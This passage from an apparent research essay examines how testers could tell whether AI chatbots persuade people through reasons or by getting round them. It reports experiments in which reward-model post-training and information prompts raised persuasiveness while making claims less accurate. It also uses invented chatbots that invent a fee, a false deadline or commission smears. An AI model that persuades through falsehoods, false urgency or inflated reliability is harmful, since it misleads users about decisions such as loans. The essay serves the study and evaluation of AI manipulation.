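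Critics replied that the useful question is when people can report accurately. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people's reports are reliable when they describe something already in their attention, and unreliable when they have to infer a process they never noticed. "What are you thinking?" is therefore a better question than "Why did you change your mind?" Someone who talked only to the warm chatbot can't observe how a plain one would have affected them, so they can't say how much the warmth mattered. The explanations that Costello and colleagues collected after their conspiracy conversations are also limited by the wording of the question. The researchers asked persuaded people what about "the AI's comments" had been persuasive, which steers people away from mentioning anything else, such as the status of the machine.

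### Reading the conspiracy transcripts

Transcripts record what people wrote to the AI before they gave their final rating, without a researcher asking them for reasons. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own close reading of the published transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments. The chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words in these conversations, guided by one short paragraph of instructions. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and summaries of what the other person has said, although the instructions didn't mention it.

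Wardle and colleagues were particularly interested in people who resisted, some of whom rejected the chatbot because of what they took it to be. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses", and others treated it as gullible or as the work of liberal programmers. Wardle and colleagues use the term "negative anthropomorphism" for attributing unflattering human qualities to a machine. They argue that experimenters who don't measure how people see the AI may credit its arguments with effects that depend on those perceptions.

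The transcripts are good evidence that such perceptions exist, but the quotations don't show how common or influential they were. The conspiracy experiments that removed the AI's evidence partly address the worry. Random assignment should have made people's initial views of AI similar in every version, so those views can't explain why the version without facts did so much worse. They could still explain why one person accepted a piece of evidence and another didn't.

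Some resistance also looks like reasoning. One participant told the chatbot that they were "not as quick to trust official government sources" as proof of transparency. Wardle and colleagues list this as an example of negative anthropomorphism, but a careful thinker could object to that kind of evidence, and a coder who marked the remark as hostility to the machine would overlook the participant's reason.

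Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, coded the AI's side of such conversations sentence by sentence. They ran two experiments within days of major news events, when few facts were available. The first, with 472 participants, followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Every participant believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Some argued with an AI about it, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted with the AI about something else. Arguing with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points in each experiment compared with the unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively compared with the list.

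In conversations about the Trump shooting, the share of the AI's sentences that used logic, facts and evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories. The AI spent more of its sentences stressing how much was still unknown (up 7.2 points), pointing people to credible sources (up 6.2) and asking them questions (up 5.2). In the Kirk conversations, when more was known, the AI's mix of approaches was close to that of the earlier conversations, except that it talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

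The Trump results don't necessarily mean that the AI could persuade people with fewer reasons, because the coding scheme counts "emphasizing unknowns" separately from reasoning. The scheme's example of that strategy is a sentence asking someone to distinguish a lack of full transparency from a deliberate cover-up, which is a good argument. The list of facts may also have had little effect because it didn't address anyone's particular theory. Comparing the AI with the list resembles the plain-sheet control that would help in other bypass tests, but this list lacked some of the arguments as well as the conversation. The researchers coded what the AI wrote but didn't randomly vary its strategies, so the coding can't establish which sentences changed people's minds.

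### Estimating what passed through the reasons

Mediation analysis splits the effect of a message into a part that passes through an intermediate step, such as people's thoughts, and a part that doesn't:

total effect = a × b + direct effect

If the intermediate step is the number of thoughts favouring loan A, *a* is how many more such thoughts the chatbot group lists than the control group, and *b* is how much higher ratings are for each extra thought among people in the same group. If the chatbot adds two favourable thoughts, and each goes with 3 more points, 2 × 3 = 6 points pass through the thoughts. If the total effect is 10 points, the remaining 4 are the direct effect. A tester might conclude that 60 per cent of the chatbot's influence worked through reasoning.

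That conclusion requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the thoughts and the ratings. In the following invented experiment, half the borrowers in each group already distrust the bank that offers loan B. Their distrust leads them to have more thoughts in favour of A, and separately raises their ratings of A when they reconsider.

| Borrowers | Thoughts favouring A | Rise in rating of A |
|---|---|---|
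| Control group, trust B's bank | 1 | 0 points |
| Control group, distrust B's bank | 3 | 6 points |
| Chatbot group, trust B's bank | 3 | 10 points |
| Chatbot group, distrust B's bank | 5 | 16 points |

The chatbot raises ratings by 10 points and adds two thoughts, whether or not the borrower trusts the bank. Within each group, ratings rose 6 points more for people who had two more thoughts, so *b* is 3 and a × b is 6. But thoughts have no effect on ratings in this example, so the correct indirect effect is zero. Distrust causes the whole association between thoughts and ratings within the groups. Even if the chatbot had added all 10 points by pressuring people, the tester would still have concluded that most of its influence was reasoned.

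Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake. It makes the two groups equally distrustful on average, so the total effect and *a* are sound. But nobody randomly assigned people their thoughts, so *b* is still a correlation. The general formula for the error, when the message is random and the relationships are linear, is:

estimated b = true b + (covariance of the leftovers ÷ variance of the leftover thoughts)

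The leftovers are the differences in thoughts and ratings that the message and the thoughts don't explain. They tend to be correlated whenever something like distrust affects both, and in the example the second term is 3. If coders make many random errors when measuring thoughts, *b* shrinks towards zero, and an honest chatbot's influence can appear to bypass people's thinking.

John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha set out these difficulties in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010). They recommend experiments over purely observational mediation analysis, but argue that even experiments on the intermediate step leave serious problems. For instance, testers could play a distracting noise to a randomly chosen half of the borrowers. The noise would reduce the number of thoughts they had, but it might also annoy them, which could affect their ratings directly. The result would also apply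 only to borrowers whose thinking the noise disrupted.

Differences between people can make a × b wrong even if the experiment changes only their thoughts. Suppose the chatbot gives half the borrowers two extra thoughts each, which don't affect their ratings. The other half get no extra thoughts, although each one would have moved their ratings 6 points. The average *a* is 1 and the average *b* is 3, so a × b is 3 points, even though the extra thoughts didn't change anyone's rating.

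The intermediate step also has to happen before the outcome. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people how much they had argued against the chatbot in their minds, and those who had seen its secret instructions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The instructions may have prompted counterarguments that weakened the chatbot's effect. But people answered this question after rating the policy, and someone who noticed that their rating had barely moved might have inferred that they had argued back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore don't claim to have shown a causal chain.

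Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reduce the indirect effect (a × b) to zero. They can also measure likely influences, such as distrust, beforehand. Both steps make a mediation estimate more credible, but it is still not an experimental result.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

The largest published experiments on AI persuasion also rely on an intermediate step, the number of factual claims an AI makes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The AI argued for an assigned position using one of eight randomly chosen persuasion strategies, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A model with web search rated the accuracy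 of 466,769 of the AI's claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most successful prompt told the AI to use facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts based on moral reframing and on deep canvassing, a method that relies on listening and sharing personal stories, did worse than that basic prompt. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

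Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, made a larger difference. In one method, a separate "reward model" predicted how much a reply would change someone's belief. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers compared this with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate dialogues that had persuaded people. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and prompting by up to 27 per cent. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of claims rated accurate.

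| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning of open models on persuasive dialogues | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to fabricate information (one open model) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference in persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Claim counts explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested, and 75 per cent among models that commercial developers had post-trained. The information prompt increased the number of claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than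 10 to more than 25. In the formula, *a* is about 15 claims and *b* is 0.30, so the extra claims would account for about 4.5 points if they caused the change in persuasion.

That condition needs the same scrutiny as any *b*, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also produce better arguments or a more confident tone. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight strategies it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a version of the AI that made a third fewer claims was no less persuasive. The difference may be that believers in a specific theory need the right rebuttal, while additional facts are more useful to people discussing an unfamiliar policy.

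The claims also became less accurate as their number grew. About 81 per cent of all the AI's claims were accurate, but the information prompt lowered the share from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5. An AI that has to find 25 claims in a few minutes may use less reliable ones, and a reward model that scores only belief change does not penalise them. The researchers estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would produce 15.9 points of persuasion, with 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

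A case with 25 claims could persuade more people than one with ten because it contains more true claims, so its greater effect does not show that people responded to falsehoods as readily as to facts. At 78 per cent accuracy, ten claims include about eight true ones and two false ones. At 62 per cent, 25 claims include about fifteen or sixteen true ones and nine or ten false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims added persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims, and they lean towards regarding inaccuracy as a by-product.

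Their experiment with fabricated information only weakly supports that view, because the instruction barely worked. It made only 2.5 per cent more of the claims inaccurate, which is one extra inaccurate claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that lied freely.

The no-facts experiments don't show whether people weighed the facts, and neither does the link between claims and persuasion, because the number of claims describes the AI's text and not what readers did with it. People who had 25 claims in an average nine-minute conversation would have had about 22 seconds for each, including time to read the rest of the message and write a reply, so few can have checked many of them. Participants also said they learned more in the conditions that persuaded them more, but people who believe a false claim will feel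 they have learned something too.

Accepting claims without checking them can be reasonable when the source is usually right, and most of these claims were true. But the prompt made the AI less reliable, and participants had no way to see this. Their reasoning could have been sound for a source that was right 80 per cent of the time, yet made them too trusting of one that was right 56 per cent of the time.

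Testers could separate these explanations by showing each participant 20 claims and randomly varying whether none, a quarter or half of them are false. They could also give half the participants a search engine and enough time to use it, and correct the false claims for everyone afterwards. If false claims persuaded only the participants without a search engine, those participants would have lacked the means to judge the claims, not the willingness. If false claims persuaded both groups equally, the testers would have much better grounds to suspect that people were responding to something other than what the claims said.

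## Whether the change lasts and survives counterarguments

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's beliefs within minutes of the influence. Another possible bypass test is to measure how much of a chatbot's effect remains a month later, or after people have heard the opposing case. In theory, beliefs that people have reasoned their way into last and hold up against counterarguments, whereas beliefs that rest on a warm tone or a respected name fade or give way.

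### Why thinking should make beliefs last

The prediction comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out as seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). According to the seventh postulate, attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing messages better than changes that come mostly from cues.

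The proposed reason is that thinking connects a new belief to other beliefs. A borrower who has worked out that loan B's fee outweighs its lower rate has connected the belief that A is better to a calculation and to what they know about bank charges. If a broker later praises B's interest rate, the borrower can explain why A is still better. A borrower who picked A because the chatbot seemed nice has no such reply, and no other reason to prefer A once that impression fades. Chaiken (1980) found some support for this explanation, in that opinion changes lasted better when they depended on a message's content than when they depended on who delivered it.

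Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) tested both persistence and resistance by comparing people high and low in need for cognition. *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes* (Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues, 2013) describes the persistence experiment, which used an advertisement for a new product. The advertisement persuaded both groups equally, but over the next two days the attitudes of people high in need for cognition decayed less. In the resistance experiment, people high in need for cognition also held on to their new attitude better when they read a message arguing the opposite. A test straight after the first message would have missed both differences.

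Cárdaba and colleagues ran a similar persistence experiment with 76 students in Madrid. Some read a message in favour of South American immigrants, with seven strong arguments and cues such as prestigious sources. The others read about swipe cards for the university. Immediately afterwards, the first group rated immigrants at 6.07 on a nine-point scale and the second at 5.03, and need for cognition made no detectable difference to the message's effect. Two days later, the message still had a clear effect on students high in need for cognition but no detectable effect on those low in it.

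This study is weak evidence for a test that might be used to decide whether a company can release a chatbot. It was small, and its reported statistics imply that only about 59 of the 76 students were in the second analysis. Researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, so the students who do may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as memory. In the much larger Many Labs 3 project, the same trait didn't affect how people responded to strong and weak arguments.

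Researchers can avoid the assignment problem by varying how much a topic matters to people. In *Multiple Routes to Resisting Attitude Change*, Wegener and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment of this kind by Petty, Haugtvedt and others. Everyone read a strong message that cited three expert sources, which moved people to the same position whether or not the topic affected them. A weak message for the opposite view then shifted people with little at stake more than those with a lot at stake.

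Wegener and colleagues also raise a possible objection: the careful readers may simply have followed the better arguments, which were all on one side, while the others followed the experts in each message. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) addressed this by presenting two messages about building nuclear power stations, one for and one against, in both orders. Pretests had shown the messages to be equally strong. People who thought the stations might be built in or near their own state were influenced more by the first message, while people who thought the stations were for distant states were influenced more by the second.

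The result counts against the critic's objection but creates a problem for a bypass test. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the messages should make no difference, so the careful readers gave the first message too much weight. They also wrote more counterarguments to the second message. Their resistance came from thinking, but they used some of that thinking to defend a view they already had.

### Measuring at four points

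In the basic persuasion experiment, people rate a claim before the conversation and straight after it. A full test of an AI's influence would add two more ratings. After the second rating, a random half of each group would read a message for the other side, such as one in favour of loan B, and everyone would rate the claim again. They would rate it a final time a month later.

The control group needs the opposing message too, because it would also change the views of people who had never talked to the chatbot. The half of each group that doesn't read it shows how views change over time without it. The testers could also vary when people read the opposing message. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read a message that prepared them for misleading claims about climate science, and then saw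 such claims immediately or about 10 or 30 days later.

On the usual reading, an effect that lasts the month and survives the opposing message came from reasoning, and one that disappears without any challenge came from a cue. An effect might also last until someone first challenges the belief and then collapse, which suggests that people never examined the belief. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found this weakness in beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People were easily swayed because they had never needed to defend these beliefs.

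The effect could even grow over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and his colleagues noticed it when they showed American soldiers a propaganda film during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that viewers at first discounted the film as propaganda, but gradually stopped associating that reason for doubt with the film's content. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found it mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message, not before it.

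In a sleeper effect, a belief gets stronger as people lose a good reason to doubt it, which would reverse the usual reading. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a card revealing the chatbot's secret instructions halved the chatbot's effect. If participants later remembered the arguments but not the card, some of that effect could return. Pratkanis's results suggest this is less likely because participants saw the card before the chat rather than after it.

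If people who felt tricked are less likely to come back after a month, the effect will look more durable than it was. Testers can check how much of the effect remains if they assume that everyone who left went back to their starting rating. This assumption is cautious if a durable effect would count in the chatbot's favour. When most people leave, the check stops being informative because the result depends almost entirely on the assumption.

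### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The first large AI result of this kind was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants talked to GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, either about their theory or, in the control group, about an unrelated topic. Arguing with the AI reduced belief by about 20 per cent. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group.

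The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. On average, belief in the theory hadn't detectably changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way. About 14 per cent of people didn't complete the follow-up, but when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. These two-month figures come from about 760 of the 2,190 believers.

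The conversations also reduced belief in theories that the AI never mentioned. In the first experiment, average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points. This fits the idea that reconsidering one belief changes related ones, although people might also have become warier of admitting that they believe any conspiracy theory.

The two-month result is usually read as strong evidence of reasoning, and it agrees with the later experiments in which the AI lost most of its effect when it couldn't use evidence. But at the follow-up, participants only gave the same ratings again. They weren't shown a new case for the conspiracy theory, so the follow-up measured whether the change lasted, not whether it would survive counterarguments. Participants may have come across their old theory online during those two months, but the researchers didn't control this exposure.

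A further experiment could check whether persistence distinguishes reasons from cues. When Costello and colleagues later tested a version without facts, belief still fell by 3.8 points. Testers could also contact those participants two months later. If the small fall lasted as well as the large one, persistence would be weak evidence of how the AI had produced either.

A lasting change in one belief also doesn't mean that people have become better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) examines whether people learn to judge claims for themselves or come to rely on the chatbot. The conversations it studied reduced belief in misinformation but didn't build a lasting skill at judging claims independently.

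### Political views and repeated conversations

Influence on political issues seems to fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in one of their experiments a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes such follow-ups as rare, though it mentions one study in which changes in policy attitudes persisted over five weeks.

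These results don't show that the conspiracy believers had reasoned and the British participants hadn't. The conspiracy conversations concerned a belief each person already held, whereas many of the British participants had probably thought little about their policy before and may not have thought about it since. During the month they could also have heard the other side from friends or the news.

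In the Talk2AI study, reported in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians each hold four conversations with an AI, a week apart. Each participant kept the same model, one of four, and the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety) throughout. After each conversation, participants rated how strong they found their own initial arguments and how much the AI had changed their views.

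People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Their own reports of changed opinions varied more, and people who trusted AI more reported more change. Carrillo and colleagues interpret these reports as a feeling of having been influenced, which may not be a lasting change of belief. If they're right, a tester who relies on people's own reports would overestimate an AI's effect on their beliefs.

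The paper's title overstates what the design can show. The researchers describe no control group, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed without the AI. They also collected the first rating after the first conversation, so any early jump in belief went unmeasured. The platform encouraged participants to look for mistakes in the AI's replies, which may have helped them keep their views. Only 814 of the 2,545 people the researchers invited finished all four conversations, and people who stay for four weeks may be unusually patient or fond of chatbots.

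### Beliefs that last without good reasons

Many beliefs last for decades without much reasoning behind them. Erber, Hodges and Wilson mention that the political attitudes of civil rights workers changed little over 20 years, and that prejudiced and racist opinions notoriously resist change. Civil rights workers and prejudiced people might both defend their views firmly, and they would get the same score on a durability test.

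A false fact can support a belief for as long as nobody corrects it. The borrower who believed the invented €900 fee on loan B did the arithmetic correctly and may still remember the answer a year later. Corrections can also wear off. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* that warnings on fake news headlines helped for a short time, but partisan bias returned. They suggest that people remember the headline but no longer connect it with the warning, as in the sleeper effect.

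Repetition can make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They disagree about how the effect should change with time. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that it should grow if people forget where they first saw a statement and credit it to another source, but shrink if it depends on the statement feeling familiar. Long delays are less well studied. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* sorted about 360 results by delay, and only 41 came from tests more than a week after people saw the statement. A chatbot that someone uses every day could offset any fading by repeating the claim.

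Commitment can also make a change last. Eric Knowles and Jay Linn, writing in the same book as Wegener, call it "a powerful glue" and cite a 1978 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, in which people who had agreed to take part in a study often kept their promise after learning that the study began at 7 a.m. The borrower who hurried to beat the invented midnight deadline may have signed the contract and told their family about it. A month later, the borrower may rate loan A highly because they're stuck with it.

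In one experiment, people copied statements, supposedly as handwriting samples for lie-detection research, and then faced an attack on their attitude. Those who had copied assertions of confidence resisted better than those who had copied neutral statements. Copying counterarguments gave no protection, perhaps because it kept people from thinking of their own. So a chatbot that got users to repeat "I'm sure about this" might pass a resistance test that a chatbot supplying rebuttals would fail.

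A persuader can also deliberately build resistance to counterarguments. McGuire found that people defended a belief better after seeing a weak attack on it and a rebuttal, an effect he called inoculation, after vaccines. The protection often worked about as well against arguments the rebuttal hadn't covered. Health campaigners use inoculation to help teenagers refuse cigarettes, but a chatbot selling a bad loan could also use it, by raising and rebutting a weak objection so that the borrower is ready to dismiss better ones.

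### Strong and weak counterarguments

Reasoned beliefs can fail a durability test as well. Someone may forget the figures that persuaded them and return to their old habit of trusting the lowest interest rate, or they may learn something new. Suppose a broker shows the borrower who switched to loan A that A requires a €500 insurance policy, which makes it €240 more expensive than B. If the borrower goes back to B, they are responding to reasons, just as they did when they first switched. A test that counted this as the belief failing to last would penalize the chatbot for persuading someone with an open mind.

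Testers can avoid this by giving some people a strong counterargument and others a weak one, then comparing how far each group moves. This applies the argument-strength gap to the counterargument. The strong counterargument could be the insurance policy, and the weak one could be that a colleague took out loan B and was pleased with it.

In the table, Heron is a third invented chatbot, after Wren and Finch. It tells borrowers that anyone who recommends loan B is probably earning a commission. All the numbers are made up.

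| Conversation | Rise in rating of A | Fall after weak counterargument | Fall after strong counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic (control) | 0 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| Wren | 14 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Finch | 14 points | 9 points | 10 points |
| Heron | 14 points | 1 point | 2 points |

Wren's users respond to the counterarguments much as the control group does, ignoring the colleague's opinion and taking the insurance seriously. Finch's users change their minds in response to almost any counterargument, so their new belief probably had little support. Heron's users barely change their minds even when they learn that their loan costs more. A test that measured only how well the effect survived would rank Heron the best of the three, even though it left its users less able to respond to a good reason than a conversation about something else would have.

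Heron might still have an innocent explanation. If it had given borrowers overwhelming evidence for loan A, one fact about insurance shouldn't shift them much. The testers could check by giving other borrowers the same facts on a plain sheet, without the remark about commissions. If those borrowers fall by 9 points after the strong counterargument, the remark made people resist it.

Each person should receive only one counterargument. Zakary Tormala and Petty found that people who resist an attack on their view can become surer of it, especially when they think hard about the attack, so a weak counterargument could protect against a strong one that follows it. Giving each person only one makes the experiment expensive, because testing one chatbot takes six groups. The chatbot's users and the control group must each be split into people who receive a strong counterargument, a weak one or none.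 If ratings varied as much as in the earlier test of Finch and Wren, even 3,000 people would leave a margin of error of about 4 points when comparing the chatbot's gap with the control group's.

The comparison would also fail to identify the chatbot that invented the €900 fee as manipulative. A borrower who sees the real contract will probably drop the belief at once, as a reasonable person should, and the testers will count them as another user who responds to strong counterarguments. Outside the experiment, that borrower may never see the contract for loan B, because the lie gave them a good reason to stop considering the loan.

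## The objection that ordinary reasoning relies on shortcuts

A friend who works in a bank says "Take loan A, that's the one I'd get", and the borrower takes it. Her advice would fail most of the tests described so far. Weak reasons would have worked about as well as strong ones, because the borrower was relying on the friend, not on her reasons. Taking out the facts would have made no difference, since she gave none. The same words from a stranger would have had much less effect. If asked to list their thoughts, the borrower would probably write "she knows about this stuff", which is about the speaker, not the loans.

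Few people would say that the friend manipulated anyone. People settle most questions this way because nobody has time to weigh all the evidence about every loan, medicine and news story they come across. If testers count every use of a heuristic as bypassed reasoning, they will flag nearly all influence, and a flag will no longer help them find manipulation. Some psychologists and philosophers go further and argue that using a shortcut is itself a way of weighing reasons, so a bypass test has hardly anything to detect.

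### Cues as evidence

According to the elaboration likelihood model, arguments and delivery cues persuade people by different routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that there is only one. In their example, a Dr Smith says that freon, a gas used in household appliances, destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so Smith's claim about freon is enough to persuade them. Another has no opinion about the ozone layer but believes that experts are right, and knows that Smith is an expert. Both are persuaded by applying a general rule to a particular fact. "Friends give good advice" is another such rule, which some people accept and others don't.

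Many experiments seemed to show that cues matter mainly to people who aren't thinking hard. Kruglanski and Thompson looked at 13 influential ones and judged that in every case the cue was easier to take in than the arguments. The cue came before the arguments in nine experiments and alongside them in the other four. In the 1981 exam experiment, for instance, students read a short statement about the source and then heard eight arguments. Those with nothing at stake may have relied on the source because the statement was short and came first.

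To check, the researchers made the cue long. About 100 students at the University of Maryland read a man's one-page CV, which presented him as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education, and then his letter in favour of a final-year exam. Among students whose own university might adopt the exam, those who read the expert's CV rated it 1.2 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who read the other CV. Among students whose university was not involved, there was no detectable difference. This is the reverse of the 1981 result. In a second experiment, in which every student had something at stake, the expert's advantage was about 1.5 points, but it disappeared among students who had to remember a nine-digit number while they read.

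The experiments were small, with about 25 students in each group, and one result looks odd. Distracted students who read the non-expert's letter liked the exam most. The theory was also controversial. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, replied to 15 commentaries, including ones by Petty and colleagues and by Chaiken and colleagues. Still, the experiments make it hard to assume that people who respond to a source aren't thinking, since they may be studying the speaker's credentials as carefully as they would an argument.

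Testers can't use Kruglanski and Thompson's theory to clear a chatbot of manipulation, because it counts a fact as evidence if it fits a rule that the listener believes, however bad the rule. If someone believes that people who use emojis are honest, they are reasoning from evidence when a row of emojis persuades them. By that standard almost nothing bypasses reasoning. To separate good shortcuts from bad ones, testers also have to ask whether the rule is true.

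### When shortcuts beat careful weighing

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules are often more accurate than full weighing, as long as they suit the situation. One such rule, take-the-best, chooses between two options using the most reliable sign, and moves to the next sign only if the options tie. In the 1990s his research group compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every available sign, on 20 real problems such as predicting which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half the data and made predictions about the other half. Take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best used 2.4 signs on average and regression 7.7. Regression had also learned accidental patterns in the first half of the data that didn't recur in the second.

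So a borrower who decides based on one good sign may be reasoning well. But nobody had arranged the signs in those 20 problems to produce a particular answer, and a persuader can. Take-the-best is especially easy to exploit, because someone who fakes the most reliable sign can ignore the others.

Resource-rational analysis, an approach that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, takes account of the time and effort that thinking requires. Suppose that checking a chatbot's sums takes a borrower 20 minutes, which they value at €5, and that picking the wrong loan would cost them €260. If checking always catches the mistake, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above about 2 per cent. With a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred times, a borrower who doesn't check loses €2.60 on average and saves €5 worth of time. That borrower is right not to check, even though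 they would accept weak reasons as readily as strong ones.

However, the borrower has to estimate the chance of a mistake, and the chatbot can influence that estimate. If it is wrong one time in ten but sounds as though it is never wrong, a borrower who doesn't check loses €26 on average to save €5. Not checking is sensible given what the borrower believes, but the chatbot has already done the damage by giving them a false idea of how reliable it is.

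Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge what they say. On their account, people usually reach their views by intuition and are lazy and biased when they argue for them, but they are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments. In a 2016 experiment by Mercier and colleagues, participants justified their answers to logic problems and then assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid.

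This account counts against a test that looks for solitary, careful thought, because such thought is uncommon even without manipulation. But it supports comparing strong and weak arguments, since people should be good at judging someone else's case. It also suggests a risk from agreeable chatbots. If people examine arguments closely mainly when they disagree with them, they will put up little resistance to a chatbot that supplies reasons for what they already think.

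### Nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar case about nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. Nudges steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their strength, even if the person isn't conscious of it. A default works because people take it as a recommendation, and following recommendations is often reasonable. Levy therefore rejects both the opponents' claim that nudges threaten autonomy by bypassing reasoning and the reply from many supporters that people's reasoning is bypassed all the time anyway.

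One of Levy's cases comes from an experiment on lung specialists. Of those asked whether a patient needed a CT scan, 54 per cent ordered one. Of those told that a scan had been ordered but not yet done, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed this to a bias towards leaving things as they are. Levy replies that a colleague's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one. Both explanations fit the figures. An experimenter could separate them by telling some of the doctors that a software fault had placed the order. If 71 per cent still let the scan go ahead, the order was influencing them even though it was no evidence that the patient needed a scan.

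Levy also cites experiments in which reflection made judgments worse. People who analysed their reasons for liking various jams agreed less with expert ratings, and skilled handball players chose worse moves when they had longer to think. A tester who treats slow deliberation as the ideal would therefore underrate some people's best judgments.

He does not conclude that every nudge is acceptable. A badly chosen default gives people a bad reason, and he compares this to lying, which also doesn't bypass reasoning. On his account, the chatbot that invented the midnight deadline gave the borrower a false reason to hurry. Testers would still want to catch this, but they would check whether the chatbot's reasons were bad rather than whether it gave any.

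### Influence and the idea of a free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that the everyday distinction between guidance and manipulation makes sense. He wants a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a very capable future AI, and thinks he can't get one from ordinary usage.

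People tend to think their wants come from a self that nothing else causes. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated them. But everyone's wants have earlier causes, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases. The better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to divide that person's wants into their own and those that others gave them. Byrnes thinks that much of the remaining distinction depends on whether we approve of an influence, since we call it "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't.

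Byrnes then considers several ways to rescue the distinction. Testers could compare what a person wants after talking to an AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but honest information also changes what people want. Testers could require the AI not to care what people end up believing, but then it would explain things badly, since a good teacher notices when a student is confused and tries another approach. Or they could compare the person's views with those the person would reach after unlimited reflection. He thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

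Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed. One pointed out that manipulation can be described without free will, as spreading falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead another person into serving the speaker's ends. Byrnes accepted that particular cases can be described this way but doubted that it works as a general definition. Reason-responsive belief change can also be described without free will. The borrower who switched because of the €400 fee would not have switched over a €40 fee, even if every step in their thinking had a cause. This comparison requires two versions of the evidence, but it doesn't require an uncaused self.

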